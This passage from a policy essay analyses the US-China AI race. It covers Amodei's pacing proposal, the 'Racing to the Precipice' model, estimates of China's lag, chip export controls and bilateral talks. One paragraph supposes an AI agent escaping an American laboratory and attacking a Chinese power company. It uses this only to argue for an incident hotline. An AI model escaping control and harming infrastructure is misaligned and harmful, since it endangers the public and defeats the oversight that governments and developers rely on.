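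Some people think even this is too slow. President Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. Leavy (2026) endorses the slogan in the column *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, criticises Amodei and considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he agrees with Amodei that the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

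### When rivals skimp on safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of an AI race in "Racing to the Precipice" (2013). Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

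A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. By staying behind, the second team can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking can give it almost *s* − Δ. It will therefore cut its own safety to get ahead whenever *es* is greater than Δ. To stay in front, the leader can afford a safety level of at most

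*s* = Δ / *e*,

or 1 if this comes to more than 1. The table shows the results for some invented values.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

The model supports Amodei's reason for wanting a bigger lead, which is that it makes the winner safer. It also supports his critics, because more enmity between competitors makes the winner less safe. A campaign that doubled both the lead and the fear of losing would therefore leave the winner no safer.

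Knowing about the competition can make teams less careful. If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), where μ is the highest capability a team can have, so adding teams makes each of them less careful. For two teams, the level is μ/(2*e*). If both teams can see both capabilities, the leader's safety level averages at most μ/(3*e*), because the average gap between them is μ/3. A team that can see a rival close behind has to reduce safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing may hope to win by luck.

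Real developers differ from the teams in this model. Some safety work improves the product, so it doesn't slow the developer down commercially. Second place is also worth a lot, as the revenues of several AI companies show. And unlike the teams, real developers can negotiate or ask a government to restrain them all, as Amodei proposes.

The model also suggests that if American companies are only a few months apart, the one in front has little room to slow down, however far ahead of China it is. This is why Amodei's second step matters. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that competitors would need an antitrust exemption from the US government to discuss such limits.

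### Weighing the two dangers

Suppose that racing cuts the chance of an authoritarian lead from 30 to 10 percent but raises the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 20 percent. Call the loss from an authoritarian lead *A* and the loss from a catastrophe *C*. The expected loss is 0.3*A* + 0.1*C* without a race and 0.1*A* + 0.2*C* with one. Racing is better if

0.2*A* > 0.1*C*,

so an authoritarian lead has to be more than half as bad as the catastrophe. These probabilities are invented, and the answer changes a lot when they do.

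| Chance of an authoritarian lead | Chance of a catastrophe | Racing is better if an authoritarian lead is |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 30% to 10% | Rises from 10% to 12% | More than a tenth as bad |
| Falls from 30% to 10% | Rises from 10% to 20% | More than half as bad |
| Falls from 30% to 20% | Rises from 10% to 20% | Worse than the catastrophe |
| Falls from 30% to 25% | Rises from 10% to 20% | More than twice as bad |

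Adding the losses slightly exaggerates the benefit of racing, because it hardly matters who was ahead if a catastrophe kills everyone. If the two risks are independent and we count an authoritarian lead only when there is no catastrophe, the threshold in the main example rises from 50 to about 53 percent.

What *A* includes matters more. An authoritarian lead might not end in permanent authoritarian rule over the world. If one such lead in four ended that way, permanent rule was as bad as the catastrophe, and the other leads did little harm, *A* would be a quarter of *C*, and racing would be a mistake in the main example. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would almost certainly end in permanent rule would reach the opposite conclusion from the same probabilities.

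A democratic lead can also cause harm. If its expected harm is *D*, and racing replaces an authoritarian lead with a democratic one, the condition becomes *A* > 0.5*C* + *D*. If *D* is a fifth of *C*, an authoritarian lead has to be more than 70 percent as bad as the catastrophe. Limits on domestic surveillance and military AI reduce *D*, which strengthens the case for a democratic lead.

Pacing combined with export controls is a third option, besides racing and doing nothing. Suppose it gives a 15 percent chance of an authoritarian lead and a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe. It then beats doing nothing if an authoritarian lead is more than about 13 percent as bad as the catastrophe. Racing beats pacing only if an authoritarian lead is more than 1.6 times as bad. On these numbers, most people who fear both dangers should prefer pacing, provided the controls work and companies slow down.

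### How far behind is China?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, so the article suggests adding about two months because American companies often keep their best models private for longer. Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

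A more useful number for policy is how far behind China would be if it couldn't learn from American models. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that this advantage should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese companies recover about half of it through distillation. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies also gain from following in other ways, such as buying older training data cheaply or copying techniques that American companies have already tested.

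A slowdown might therefore shorten the US lead by less than people expect. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them. Giving up computing power would also shorten the lead by less than it seems. Going from two to sixteen takes three doublings, so on IFP's estimate each doubling adds a little over three months, and American companies that gave up half their computing power would eventually lose about that much of their lead. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

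That conclusion depends on a rough estimate of how much Chinese companies learn from American ones. If Chinese companies rely on distillation less than IFP thinks, holding back American models would slow them less. American companies have also made distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new protections have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Code is especially hard to protect because developers can see what a model does on their own computers. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

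The evidence therefore supports the premise that democracies can keep a lead for a while even at a slower pace, but it doesn't show that they could stop for years without losing it.

### Controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In April 2025 the government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed to comply with earlier limits, then allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 percent of the revenue. In September 2026 the United States was still keeping Nvidia's latest chips out of China, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

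Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei supports. The MATCH Act would press allies that make chip-making equipment, such as the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt American limits. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales to China as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would make smuggling harder by requiring exported chips to have a way of confirming their location.

The state newspaper China Daily, in an editorial quoted by Tom's Hardware, cites cheap and capable Chinese models such as Kimi K3 as evidence that American restrictions have failed. But these models don't prove that the controls do nothing, since China might have caught up completely without them. IFP's estimate suggests that computing power still matters a great deal. A better objection is that the controls give China a strong reason to make its own chips. The advantage would then last only a few years,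 and resentment of the controls might long outlast it. Amodei would accept this, because he thinks the next few years matter most.

Chip controls also fit his new position better than most other ways of staying ahead, because they don't require an American company to skip a safety test. But they do little to stop a government from surveilling its own people, since it can run face recognition on older chips.

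### Repression at home and danger abroad

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, accepts that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much, and how a slightly better model would give it military domination when wars also depend on factories, energy, alliances and engineers.

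Treating citizens badly is weak evidence of a plan to conquer other countries. Franco's dictatorship in Spain was brutal at home but had modest ambitions abroad, while two democracies, the United States and Britain, led the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The case against China has to rest on evidence about its foreign policy. The most obvious evidence is its claim to Taiwan, which it has refused to rule out taking by force. That justifies helping Taiwan defend itself, but it doesn't show that China would use an AI lead to dominate the world.

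Amodei replies that powerful AI might make conquest much easier. Like Aschenbrenner, he thinks it might find nuclear submarines, and he adds that it might disable the satellites that detect missile launches. He also thinks a country could win through propaganda and surveillance, with no clear moment when the victim would use nuclear weapons. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

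However, three years is about five times the gap Epoch measures. A small Chinese lead would be decisive only if it grew quickly, through AI that builds better AI. If American companies limit the speed of that process, as Amodei now wants, the danger is that China won't. He therefore needs either an agreement with China or controls strong enough to keep it well behind.

### Talk that makes a race

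A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, accuses Amodei of a childish view in which good countries must win an arms race against autocrats. It warns that this makes a world war more likely, and notes that such a race would be very profitable for his company. The policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci makes a milder criticism in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He says it is unrealistic to call China a grave danger and expect it to negotiate. He cites a study that found negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, though he admits it didn't study political leaders.

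The Chinese government announced a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so American talk did not create this competition. Amodei has long worried about racing. He told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. He therefore sees a clear American lead as a way to make restraint possible.

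Still, words and plans can affect how much each side fears losing (the "enmity" in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model). Amodei's proposal to disrupt autocracies from within seems especially likely to increase that fear. If Chinese leaders think an American lead means the end of their rule, they have a strong reason to cut safety work to prevent that lead. A lead used only to protect democracies from attack would frighten them less.

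A foreign threat can also become an excuse for surveillance at home. A 2019 presentation for the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, discussed why China might overtake the United States. It called mass surveillance a "killer application" for deep learning, according to a copy that the privacy group EPIC obtained. Officials who see surveillance as a competitive advantage may be tempted to adopt it.

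The commission described a rival's advantage without recommending it, and its final report in 2021 called for stronger protection of privacy and civil liberties. Amodei's limits on domestic use are another answer, but his own warning that the other side could win everything works against them. A government that believes him will look for exceptions to those limits, and many of the exceptions will be secret.

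### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. In his essay at the end of September, Amodei praised the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, though neither limits what the two countries may build.

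A hotline could still be useful. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the attack wasn't deliberate. Both governments could also learn from each other's accidents without revealing how to build a better model.

Limits on development would be much harder to negotiate. According to Infobae, Amodei compares a speed limit on AI that builds AI to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles, and considers such a limit barely possible. The first SALT agreements came in 1972, nine years after Washington and Moscow set up their hotline, and they worked partly because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Inspectors might be able to count the chips in a large datacentre, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether those chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design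 the next model.

The two sides also disagree about whether an American lead would make cooperation with China easier. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic writes that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this would strengthen efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety. A country far behind might accept limits that also bind the leader, but it might equally suspect a plan to keep it in second place. China Daily has complained that the coordination Amodei proposes sounds like a club that wrote its rules before saying who was invited. The Soviet Union entered the SALT talks only after it had nearly caught up in long-range missiles.

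The same editorial says that treating AI as a zero-sum game makes cooperation harder, and calls for the two countries to work together on dangers that neither can manage alone. The editorial appeared in state media, so this appeal may be only public relations. But Chinese regulators have also warned about losing control of AI in their safety frameworks, which suggests that the two governments share at least that fear.

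In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Until such tools exist, neither government can easily check whether the other is keeping a promise to slow down. This is a good reason to doubt that they could reach a strict agreement now, but they have only just begun to talk, so it doesn't show that they never will.
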